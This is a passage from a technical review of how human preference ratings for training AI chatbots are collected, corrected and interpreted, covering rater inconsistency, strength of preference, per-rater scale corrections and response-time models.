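| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task | 4 | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater has a real view that is still forming | 1 | 22.0 |

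The best-known example is a non-attitude. Someone wrote "Hello", a model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the same person scored this reply 10, 50 and 100. The researchers' example of a constructed preference is a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and 54. The rater may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. In one of the artifacts, a model only repeated the user's question, and the rater scored the reply 47 one time and 1 another.

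The researchers assigned the categories themselves, and nobody asked the raters why their scores had changed. The researchers considered the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether different standards might conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently, and they report no independent check of their classifications by a second person.

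Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and none of the cases about opinions or values. This pattern was likely from the start because they had used generic content as a reason to call something a non-attitude, yet they take it as evidence that the categories are meaningful. The scores hardly distinguish the two largest categories, whose mean differences are only about three points apart.

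All 44 cases were chosen because their scores conflicted, so they can't be used to estimate how common non-attitudes are, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. Suppose 1,000 people scored the same greeting twice and 980 gave it similar scores. The other 20 would be poor evidence that people have no preferences about greetings. The rater who gave 10, 50 and 100 probably accounts for three of the 44 cases, because three scores make three conflicting pairs.

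People usually finished the PRISM task in little over an hour, so they may still have remembered an answer when they saw it again. Memory should have made their scores more alike, so the large differences are more surprising. But some of the repeated answers may have appeared together, since a model gave two answers to each later message, which could have been identical. Four of the nine published examples also include a score of exactly 50. If the slider started in the middle, some of those scores might come from people who never moved it.

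### Scores that depend on the other answers

An answer's score can also change because the answers shown with it change. If range and rank count equally in Parducci's formula, an answer six tenths of the way up a rater's imagined range scores 80 when it is the best of the four answers on the screen and 30 when it is the worst.

PRISM participants also had a practical reason to spread their scores, because the model with the highest score continued the conversation. Someone who preferred another model's greeting might have given "Hi there!" a low score of 10 to keep it from winning. A fairer test would show people the same answer again, first with the same alternatives and then with different ones.

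Earlier evidence also suggests that scores and direct comparisons can give different results. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had 13 people score single answers from 1 to 7 and 13 others compare the same answers in pairs. They combined three people's judgments for each item and checked whether the two methods favoured the same answer.

| Result | Share of 500 comparisons |
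|---|---|
| Both methods agree, including on ties | 40.6% |
| Scores tie, but the direct comparison favours one answer | 27.5% |
| Scores favour one answer, but the direct comparison is a tie | 17.5% |
| The methods favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

The two methods disagreed in 59.4 percent of cases, but most of the disagreements involved a tie. When both methods favoured an answer, they favoured the same one about two thirds of the time. The relationship is still weak. The methods agreed in 40.6 percent of all cases, and unrelated methods with the same numbers of ties and wins would have agreed in 33 percent.

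Different people gave the scores and the comparisons, so some of the disagreement comes from the people and not the method. Even among those who made comparisons, one person agreed with the majority of three others only 63 percent of the time, counting half an agreement when just one side called a tie. Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for two answers shown together, and the order of these scores differed from the order of the separate scores in 58 percent of comparisons. The two sets of scores disagreed about as often as scores and choices did, so the switch from scores to choices may not have been the main cause.

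Some raters' explanations suggest that the rating method changed what they looked for. In one case, people comparing two answers preferred the more detailed one and found the other dull, while people scoring the answers separately marked the detailed one down for not following the instructions.

How people judged the answers also affected which AI system seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using judgments from the language model GPT-3.5. Each reward model then selected the best of 64 answers to new prompts. When people compared the selected answers directly with those of a reference model, selection by the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, against 5.3 for the score-trained model. When people scored the answers one at a time, the comparison-trained model no longer had an advantage, with a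 gain of 4.3 points against 5.0 for the score-trained model.

### Lenient raters and inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency makes harm ratings too lenient. Since PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, they had three language models sort its prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

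A ratio near 1 means a rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Raters with below-median ratios gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the others, and raters' ratios correlated at −0.65 with their average harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency shifts ratings in one direction rather than averaging out.

But the ratio doesn't measure whether people would give the same score again. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about child safety 90 and every prompt about finance 20, for a ratio of 0. Another gives mild prompts 20 and severe ones 90 in both themes, for a ratio near 1. Both might repeat their scores exactly, and the second may have read the prompts more carefully. PluriHarms deliberately includes different levels of harm, so some of the variation within a theme should reflect raters noticing those differences.

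The ratio can also depend on how people use the scale. If a rater keeps all their scores within a narrow range, both variances shrink by the same factor and the ratio stays the same. But the ratio can change when scores reach either end of the scale. Suppose two raters see the same harm in ten prompts. Five prompts share a theme and deserve scores from 50 to 90, and the other five deserve 0 to 40. The first rater adds 40 points to every score and the second subtracts 40, but neither can go below 0 or above 100.

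| | Scores within the theme | Other scores | Variance within the theme | Expected variance of five random scores | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who adds 40 | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 20 | 521 | 0.04 |
| Rater who subtracts 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 250 | 361 | 0.69 |

Neither rater would change a score if asked again, yet the one with high scores looks far more consistent. For a theme with mostly mild prompts, the effect would reverse, so the overall correlation depends on the mix of themes. Scale use could have contributed a lot to the correlation of −0.65, although the example doesn't prove that it did. Repeating some prompts, or first correcting for each rater's use of the scale, would help test this.

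The same problem affects the claim that removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and classified each prompt as harmful or not by whether most scores fell above or below 50. Panels from the more consistent half of raters reached a different verdict from panels of all raters on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The 18.6 percent seems to be the sum of these two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7 percent. Removing the inconsistent raters changed only 17 verdicts, or 11.3 percent.

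Using any half of the raters would change some verdicts, because PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline prompts. The simulation should therefore have included a comparison with random halves. The more consistent raters also gave scores 13 points higher, so relying on them will push some prompts above 50, whatever the reason for their high scores.

PluriHarms also offers some evidence that raters are consistent. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a language model, 100 of one person's ratings and had it predict that person's other 50. Its average error was about 20 points, compared with 25 when it saw the group's average ratings instead. The lower error could reflect the person's views on harm, but a lasting tendency to give high or low scores would also help the model's predictions.

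### Objections to the diagnosis

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that the raters may not have paid attention. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear cases consistently, and that the wording and type of content make a difference. However, they give no figures for the raters who passed the checks, and they themselves attribute some of the artifacts to careless reading. Inattention remains a plausible explanation for part of the problem, including the score of 10 for a friendly greeting.

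Another objection is that errors average out over many ratings and that current training methods work well enough. One can reply that the errors share a direction, so they don't average out, but the evidence for a shared direction comes mainly from the inconsistency ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in practice, or whether removing or discounting inconsistent ratings would improve a reward model.

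Developers could also use statistical models that estimate how noisy each rater and each item is. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that such models would not distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. If someone chooses answer A in 75 percent of contexts, for example, that may be a weak but real preference worth learning. The distinction is useful in principle, but developers would need a reliable way to make it, and the researchers' own reading of 44 examples doesn't provide one.

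Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, with at least 20 other items between repeats. That many repeats might expose someone who answers at random, but is too few for finer comparisons. With 20 repeats and a true inconsistency rate of 20 percent, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. Raters may also still remember their first score after 20 items. For important data sets, the researchers recommend repeating 20 to 30 percent of items after one or two weeks, which is a much better test.

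Human ratings may become less important if developers rely more on tasks with checkable answers or on AI judges. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that human judgment is still central to safety training and evaluation, and that developers validate AI judges against human ratings. AI judges may also be inconsistent. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's scores disagreed with its direct comparisons in 58 percent of 42,000 cases, nearly the same rate as for people.

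### Changes in the rater's state

Repeated ratings won't reveal an influence that is present both times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distressing material may change which answers raters prefer. After hours of reading about abuse, for example, raters might favour answers that offer immediate reassurance over those that move on to advice. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift together, and their agreement would hide the change.

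Suppose a fraction f of labels comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing a reassuring answer by δ. The probability across all labels is then

p = p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the probability without the effect. If p₀ is 50 percent, a fifth of the labels are affected and δ is 15 percentage points, the overall probability rises to 53 percent. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift.

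If raters who work together also give correlated answers, a large workforce provides less independent information than it seems to. For groups of n raters whose answers have a correlation of ρ within each group, the effective number of raters is

N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective sample size is about 48. The correlation makes the average less precise but doesn't change the size of the shift.

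Training can magnify a small shift in ratings. In the standard model of paired choices, if the share of choices favouring one answer rises from 50 to 53 percent, the reward difference between the two answers grows by log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12. Developers usually use a penalty of strength λ to limit how far training can move a chatbot from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the extra reward multiplies the odds that the chatbot gives the favoured answer over the other by e^(0.12/λ), which more than triples them if λ is 0.1.

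These formulas describe what would happen if rater state had such an effect, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their numbers are only illustrations. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and there is much less evidence about people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data on whether strain changes the preferences of people who compare chatbot answers, how large the change might be, or how much of it raters share.

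Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's most direct prediction is that the longer raters have worked with distressing material, the more they will prefer reassuring answers. Only companies with records of each rater's work could test this. The pilot study they plan would send 200 prompts to three versions of an open model, Tulu 3, and measure the emotional style of the answers. It would test whether their measures work, but not whether raters' stress influenced the model. They also suggest controlled studies that compare people's preferences under neutral and stressful conditions, which would test the proposed cause directly.

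## Using strength of preference and correcting for raters in AI training

Developers often record only which of two answers a rater prefers, but a reward model trained on these choices gives every answer a numerical score. The gaps between the scores matter in training because a change that improves some of a chatbot's answers may make others worse. Developers can infer the gaps from choices, ask raters how strong their preferences are, or look for other signs of strength, such as how quickly raters decide. If they ask, they must also decide how to handle raters who use numbers differently.

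### Strength from choice frequencies

The standard way to infer strength is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers to the same prompt have rewards r_A and r_B, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 in A's favor raises A's chance to 73 percent, a difference of 2.2 to 90 percent and a difference of 4.6 to 99 percent. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choices reveal only differences in reward, since adding 10 to both rewards changes no probability.

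Raters seldom see the same pair of answers twice, so the reward model has to learn from similar pairs. Developers adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If raters choose the answer with a worked example in 90 percent of otherwise similar pairs, the model will learn to add about 2.2 to an answer's score for including one.

That 2.2 measures how reliably people choose worked examples, which may differ from how much they value them. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) illustrate the problem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* with two improvements, one that corrects an obvious spelling mistake and one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone will choose the improved answer in both cases, and if 99 percent do, the model gives each improvement a reward difference of 4.6, although the second could save a life.

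Combining different people's choices can also favor the option with the lower average value. Suppose nine people each prefer A by 1 unit of value, and a tenth prefers B by 20. A wins 90 percent of the choices, so its fitted reward is 2.2 higher than B's, even though B's average value is 1.1 units higher.

### Two developers with the same data

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best model from data that show only which answer is better for each prompt. Their proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose the first model gives a better answer to a medical question and the second writes a better letter. A developer who runs a health service would need a different model from one who sells a letter-writing tool, but the comparisons would be the same for both.

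| Developer | Value of the better medical answer | Value of the better letter | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health service | 100 | 1 | First |
| Letter-writing tool | 1 | 5 | Second |

The two developers would agree on the labels for both the medical answers and the letters. A training method that uses only such labels, however many, therefore has to choose the same model for both developers, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

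The proof depends on a trade-off. If a third model gave both the better medical answer and the better letter, the order of preference would be enough to identify it as the best. But trade-offs seem to occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through an ordinary training run, the fit to raters' choices improved overall but got worse for 27 percent of the examples.

The theorem also assumes that the labels show only the order of answers to the same prompt. If people sometimes chose the worse answer by mistake, but less often when the gap was larger, choice frequencies would contain some information about strength. The typo example shows why that information can mislead. Developers could also ask whether the medical improvement or the letter improvement matters more, which is still a question about order but compares the sizes of two gaps. So the theorem shows that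 developers need information about strength, but not that it must come from numerical ratings.

### Putting a price on a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of labelling chatbot answers, and collected over 25,000 judgments. For each pair of answers, a labeller said which was better and the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other. This took only about 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing alone. Nobody actually paid, so the usual doubts about hypothetical payment apply.

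The amounts often look sensible. One labeller gave 6.34 for a full answer to a question about data structures over an error message. Another pair, in which both answers were accurate but one was more formal and informative, got 0.13. For some labels, labellers gave a reference improvement the value 1 instead of using money, and judged other improvements relative to it, as in magnitude estimation with a modulus. Whitfill and Slocum combined both kinds of label.

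They also proved that a training method would find the best model if given enough of these amounts. The proof assumes that every extra dollar has the same value and that the amounts equal the differences in value. In terms of the two-stage model, it assumes that m = 1, meaning that people report value without distortion.

Whitfill and Slocum made the labellers comparable by dividing each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. If one labeller offers $1, $2 and $9 for three improvements and another offers $10, $20 and $90, their amounts become identical. Whitfill and Slocum justify this by pointing out that multiplying all of a person's values by a constant doesn't change what that person prefers. But when developers combine several people's values, the constants determine how much each person counts.

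To test the labels, they trained one model on the amounts and another on the order alone, then compared both models' predicted reward differences with amounts that neither had seen. The mean squared error was 55.92 percent lower for the model trained on amounts. This is evidence that there is a repeatable signal in what these labellers say they would pay, but not that the signal reflects how much they value the answers. If labellers habitually offered more for longer answers, a model could learn to predict that habit too.

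The figure may also exaggerate the signal. If the predictions of the model trained on order varied as much as the amounts but were unrelated to them, their squared error would be about twice that of predicting zero for every pair. Training on amounts teaches a model to keep its predictions small when it is unsure, which could halve the error without teaching it which improvements matter. A comparison with a model that always predicts zero would show how much of the reduction comes from smaller predictions.

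### Does training on amounts give better models?

The most direct test used pairs of simple models that differed on only three prompts, so people could judge the models as a whole. Whitfill and Slocum collected choices and money amounts for the three prompts, then asked labellers which model they preferred overall. They compared direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on choices without a separate reward model, with a version that fits money amounts instead. The table also shows results from full training runs with a 7-billion-parameter model.

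| Test | Trained on order | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model people preferred overall, 401 cases | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Ranked unseen pairs as labellers did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by amount offered | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance according to an AI judge | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
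| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The result in the first row was statistically significant. It is the best evidence that the dollar amounts measure something people care about, because it compares them with a different kind of judgment. If the same labeller gave the amounts and the overall choice, the result also doesn't depend on two people using dollars in the same way. But a labeller who had just priced three improvements might have chosen between the models by adding up the prices. Whitfill and Slocum had also tried several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after promising early results.

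The full training runs are less convincing. Both models were close to chance at ranking unseen pairs. Training on amounts helped more with pairs for which people had offered a lot, but a score weighted by those offers relies on the same measure used to train the model. Using the AI judge's ratings of importance instead avoids this problem and shows a gain of three percentage points. Results also depended on how strongly the training penalised departures from the model's starting behaviour. With a weaker penalty, the model trained on amounts ranked 65 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for the other. With a stronger penalty, both ranked 34 percent correctly.

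One simulation used a separate reward model to supply exact differences in value between answers. Training on those differences led to answers with a 50 percent higher average reward than training on the order alone, so accurate information about strength of preference can help. But the simulation didn't model how people turn their preferences into ratings, so it can't show whether those ratings are accurate enough to help.

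### Slightly better, better, much better

Graded comparisons are a more common way to ask how strong a preference is. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five annotators per item say whether one answer is slightly better, better or much better than the other, with no option for a tie. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a five-level scale in the training data for a model that handles images and text. For efficiency, annotators first see a ranking from existing reward models, which may bias their judgments towards it. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar chatbots' answers are, annotators marked preferences between answers as strong or weak and separately gave ratings from 1 to 5.

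On a scale without ties, people with no preference have to report a slight one. Developers who code "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as 1, 2 and 3 assume, as survey researchers do, that the steps between them are equal and that all raters mean the same thing by each label.

Retests suggest that labels such as "much better" and "slightly better" carry some information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared chatbot answers that used personal information about them with answers that didn't. Three days later, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons. When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9 percent), compared with 17 of 29 (58.6 percent) when they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance. It could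 also arise if the more consistent people said "much better" more often, even if no individual was more consistent about their own strong preferences.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether stated strength of preference improves a reward model. It used MultiPref, a data set in which 227 workers chose between answers and marked each preference as slight or clear. The method ranks each person's comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to give larger reward differences to clear preferences than to slight ones. Because it compares strength only within one person's ratings, it doesn't matter if some people say "clear" more readily than others. Stated strength raised the score on a separate benchmark by only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

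Ranking comparisons by how many of the four workers agreed on them, without separating the workers, raised the score by 3.0 points. Agreement is probably less noisy than one person's label, but it has the same weakness as choice frequency, since four people can all choose the response without a typo even if they only slightly prefer it.

### A separate line for each rater

Sliders allow finer ratings than graded comparisons but leave more room for personal habits. Raj (2026) proposes a correction in *PEBS* that gives each rater their own conversion from reward to score:

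score = slope × reward + offset

The reward comes from a shared reward model. The offset is the score a rater gives to an answer with a reward of zero, and the slope is how many points they add for each unit of reward. For example, a rater with an offset of 60 and a slope of 5 gives 70 to an answer with a reward of 2, and so does a rater with an offset of 30 and a slope of 20. For an answer with a reward of 3, the first rater gives 75 and the second gives 90.

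Few raters give enough scores to estimate their line precisely, so Raj pulls each estimate towards the average:

corrected slope = w × rater's slope + (1 − w) × average slope

w = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the true variance of slopes between raters, and V is the sampling variance of this rater's estimate. Suppose the average slope is 10, a rater's estimated slope is 20 and τ² is 25. If V is also 25, w is 0.5 and the corrected slope is 15. If the rater gave fewer scores and V is 100, w is 0.2 and the corrected slope is 12. Raj corrects the offset in the same way.

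*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability and accounts for it in training. In MultiPref, most raters with extremely low estimated reliability had labelled very few items, so their low scores may be weak evidence about their competence.

Raj tested the correction on 1,394 raters in PRISM, predicting scores that had played no part in fitting the lines.

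| Method | Typical prediction error, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No conversion for raters | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| Each rater's own line | 23.73 |
| Each rater's own line, pulled towards the average | 23.33 |

The correction reduced the error by 8.58 percent compared with using a single line for everyone, but an error of 23 points is still large. These simple differences between raters therefore explain only a modest part of why scores are hard to predict. The rest could come from random error, shortcomings of the reward model or raters liking different things. The correction also made predictions worse for 28 percent of raters, as expected when it pulls unusual raters towards the average.

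The corrected lines and the single line both ranked 68.34 percent of answer pairs correctly, because multiplying two rewards by the same positive slope and adding the same offset can't change which is larger. Correcting a rater's scale can therefore improve predictions of how far apart that rater's scores will be, but not of which answer the rater will prefer.

Part of the gain also remained when Raj shuffled the rewards so that they no longer matched the answers. If someone's scores average 80, a developer can predict that their next score will probably be high too, without knowing anything about the answer. The offset captures such differences between raters. Correcting only the offset reduced the error by 7.46 percent, and correcting the slope as well added about one percentage point to that reduction. Only the slope correction needed real rewards, so most of the improvement came from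 learning who gives high scores. Those high scores could reflect leniency or real satisfaction, and since people in PRISM chose their own topics, some may also have received better answers in ways the reward model missed.

On MultiPref, the correction reduced the error by only 0.47 percent. Raj attributes this to graded comparisons not fitting the method's statistical assumptions. Another likely reason is that comparisons contain little leniency to correct. A lenient rater judges both answers more favorably by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

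### Generous scores or strong feelings

Like the widely spread answers of some Dutch steelworkers, a steep slope may reflect either a generous use of numbers or stronger feelings. Suppose an extra unit of reward is worth c to a rater, and the rater adds k points for each unit of value. Then

slope = c × k

A slope of 20 could come from c = 1 and k = 20, or from c = 2 and k = 10. More ratings make the slope more precise but don't separate c from k, as with the product p × m in psychophysics. Dividing by the slope removes both the response habit and the feeling.

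Raj concludes that values account for most of the variation in slopes in PRISM, because slopes varied far more between raters than random error would explain. But a lasting response style would also produce stable differences between raters, so the comparison rules out noise as the main cause without showing whether the differences come from c or k. Slopes fitted to earlier scores did predict later ones, but the PRISM task was so short that even a temporary way of using the slider could explain this.

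Other corrections have the same ambiguity. *QoNext* (2025), a study of people's experience of chatbots, subtracts the rater's mean from each score and divides by the rater's standard deviation. *ReasonEdit* (2026), a study of how to evaluate edited images, converts each score to the percentage of the rater's scores that are no higher. This keeps the rater's ranking but discards how far apart the scores were.

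Which answer wins can depend on how the scores are corrected. In this table, three raters score the same four answers, and the last column shows the average of their scores after subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation.

| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average score | Average after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 50 | 63.3 | 0.47 |
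| B | 50 | 55 | 55 | 53.3 | 0.94 |
| C | 10 | 45 | 45 | 33.3 | −1.41 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 0.00 |

Answer A wins on the original scores and B wins after normalising. Which one should win depends on why Rater 1's scores are so far apart, and the scores alone can't settle that. Rater 1 may be a nurse who noticed that A is the only answer with a safe dose and that C could kill someone. In that case A should win, and normalising has removed the most important information in the table. Or Rater 1 may just tend to use the ends of the slider, so that their gap of 40 points means no more than a gap of 5 from the others. Then B should win, and the original average gives Rater 1 eight times the influence of each of the others.

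Normalising can also distort scores when raters judge different items. A rater who mostly sees medical questions may give scores with a large standard deviation because the answers differ in important ways. Dividing by it makes those differences look as small as the differences between birthday messages scored by another rater. Assigning items at random reduces this problem if each rater judges enough of them.

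*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) deliberately keeps participants' original ratings of how likely events were, from 0 to 100, because someone who never went above 95 may never have been certain. This argument is persuasive for probabilities, which have a meaning outside the rating task, especially since participants received guidance on the scale. It is weaker for helpfulness, where nothing outside the task determines what 95 means.

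Developers might also normalise ratings for fairness, so that nobody gets more influence by using bigger numbers. This is a reasonable way to run a vote, but it is a decision about how much each person should count, and isn't evidence that everyone cares equally.

### Do quick choices mean strong preferences?

Response times could reveal strength without asking for a number. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a person gathers noisy evidence about two answers until it favours one of them by enough to decide. The drift v is the difference in value, which pushes the evidence towards the better answer. The boundary b is how much evidence the person requires, so cautious people have a higher b. With the noise set to a standard size,

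P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

average decision time = (b/v) × (2P − 1)

where P is the probability of choosing the better answer. The formula for P is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward difference of 2bv. Choices therefore reveal only the product of caution and strength.

Suppose one labeller has b = 1 and v = 1, and another has b = 2 and v = 0.5. Both choose the better answer 88 percent of the time, but the first takes 0.76 seconds on average and the second takes 3.05. If each compared the same two answers many times, a researcher could work out both b and v from the choice frequencies and times, and would find that the first labeller's preference is twice as strong.

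Training data rarely include so many repeats. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) gives efficient ways to estimate preferences from choices and response times. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to anonymous labellers in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, and prove that one choice per person is enough to recover a group's average strength of preference, provided the model is right and everyone has the same b. This would solve the earlier problem of nine people with weak preferences and one with a strong preference.

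The method assumes that everyone is equally cautious, rather than that everyone uses numbers alike. If caution varies, the estimated boundary moves towards the boundary of the least cautious people in the group. The method would then treat some people's caution as weak preferences. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating b separately for groups that developers can identify, such as people doing different tasks, but that doesn't help with differences within a group.

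They tested the method on simulated data and on 13,793 choices between a smaller amount of money now and $10 later. They calculated a target for the average preference from each person's own choices. With 5,000 choices, the method's estimate was slightly closer to that target than an estimate from choices alone. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also reports better reward estimates, but on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

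Response times have been less useful with real labels for chatbot answers. They didn't help on MultiPref, even though Kaufmann and colleagues compared times only within the same person, because people read and decide at different speeds. They suspect that the workers' other tasks, such as explaining their choices, obscured the relationship between response time and strength of preference. Long answers also take longer to read, whatever people think of them.

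Even accurate response times might not show that the medical error matters more than the typo. People can spot a typo at a glance but may need to read carefully to notice a dangerous dose, so they might choose faster when the difference matters less. Response time shows how easily people can tell which answer they prefer, which needn't match how much the difference matters.

### Data that could separate habit from feeling

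Scores for the same kind of answer can't show whether a rater's slope is steep because of strong preferences or response habits. Other data could, because the two explanations predict different results.

| Extra data | If the rater uses a wide range of numbers | If the differences matter more to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for things people perceive alike, such as the darkness of circles | Also widely spread | Ordinary spread |
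| Scores on several topics | Steep on every topic | Steeper on topics the rater cares about |
| Repeated choices between the same answers, weeks apart | No more consistent than other people's | More consistent, if random error is similar |
| What the rater gives up to get the better answer | No more than others | More than others |

The circles are calibration questions like those for well-being. They would be easy to add, but people may use the slider differently when rating chatbot answers. Answers with a known number of planted errors would be closer to the real task, but raters may disagree about how much an error matters. Scores by topic can't distinguish someone who cares strongly about everything from someone who uses a wide range of the scale.

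Asking raters to make trade-offs is the most direct test of how much an improvement matters to them, and it doesn't require them to choose a number. Developers could show a rater two answers, one with a wrong dose and one with a typo, and offer to correct only one. If the rater chooses to correct the dose, that shows it matters more to them, even if they would have scored both improvements 40 points. Whitfill and Slocum suggest related methods for future work, including giving raters a fixed budget to divide among improvements and asking them to choose between lotteries.

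Such choices would show the relative sizes of one rater's preferences, but comparing raters requires a sacrifice that is about equally hard for all of them. Developers could ask how long each rater would wait for the answer they prefer, and then make them wait. If Rater 1 in the table would wait ten minutes to get A instead of B, and the others would wait only one minute to get B instead of A, the wide gap in Rater 1's scores probably reflects more than a habit with sliders. But ten minutes may be a much bigger sacrifice for a busy rater than for one with a free afternoon, so developers would also need some information about the raters' circumstances.
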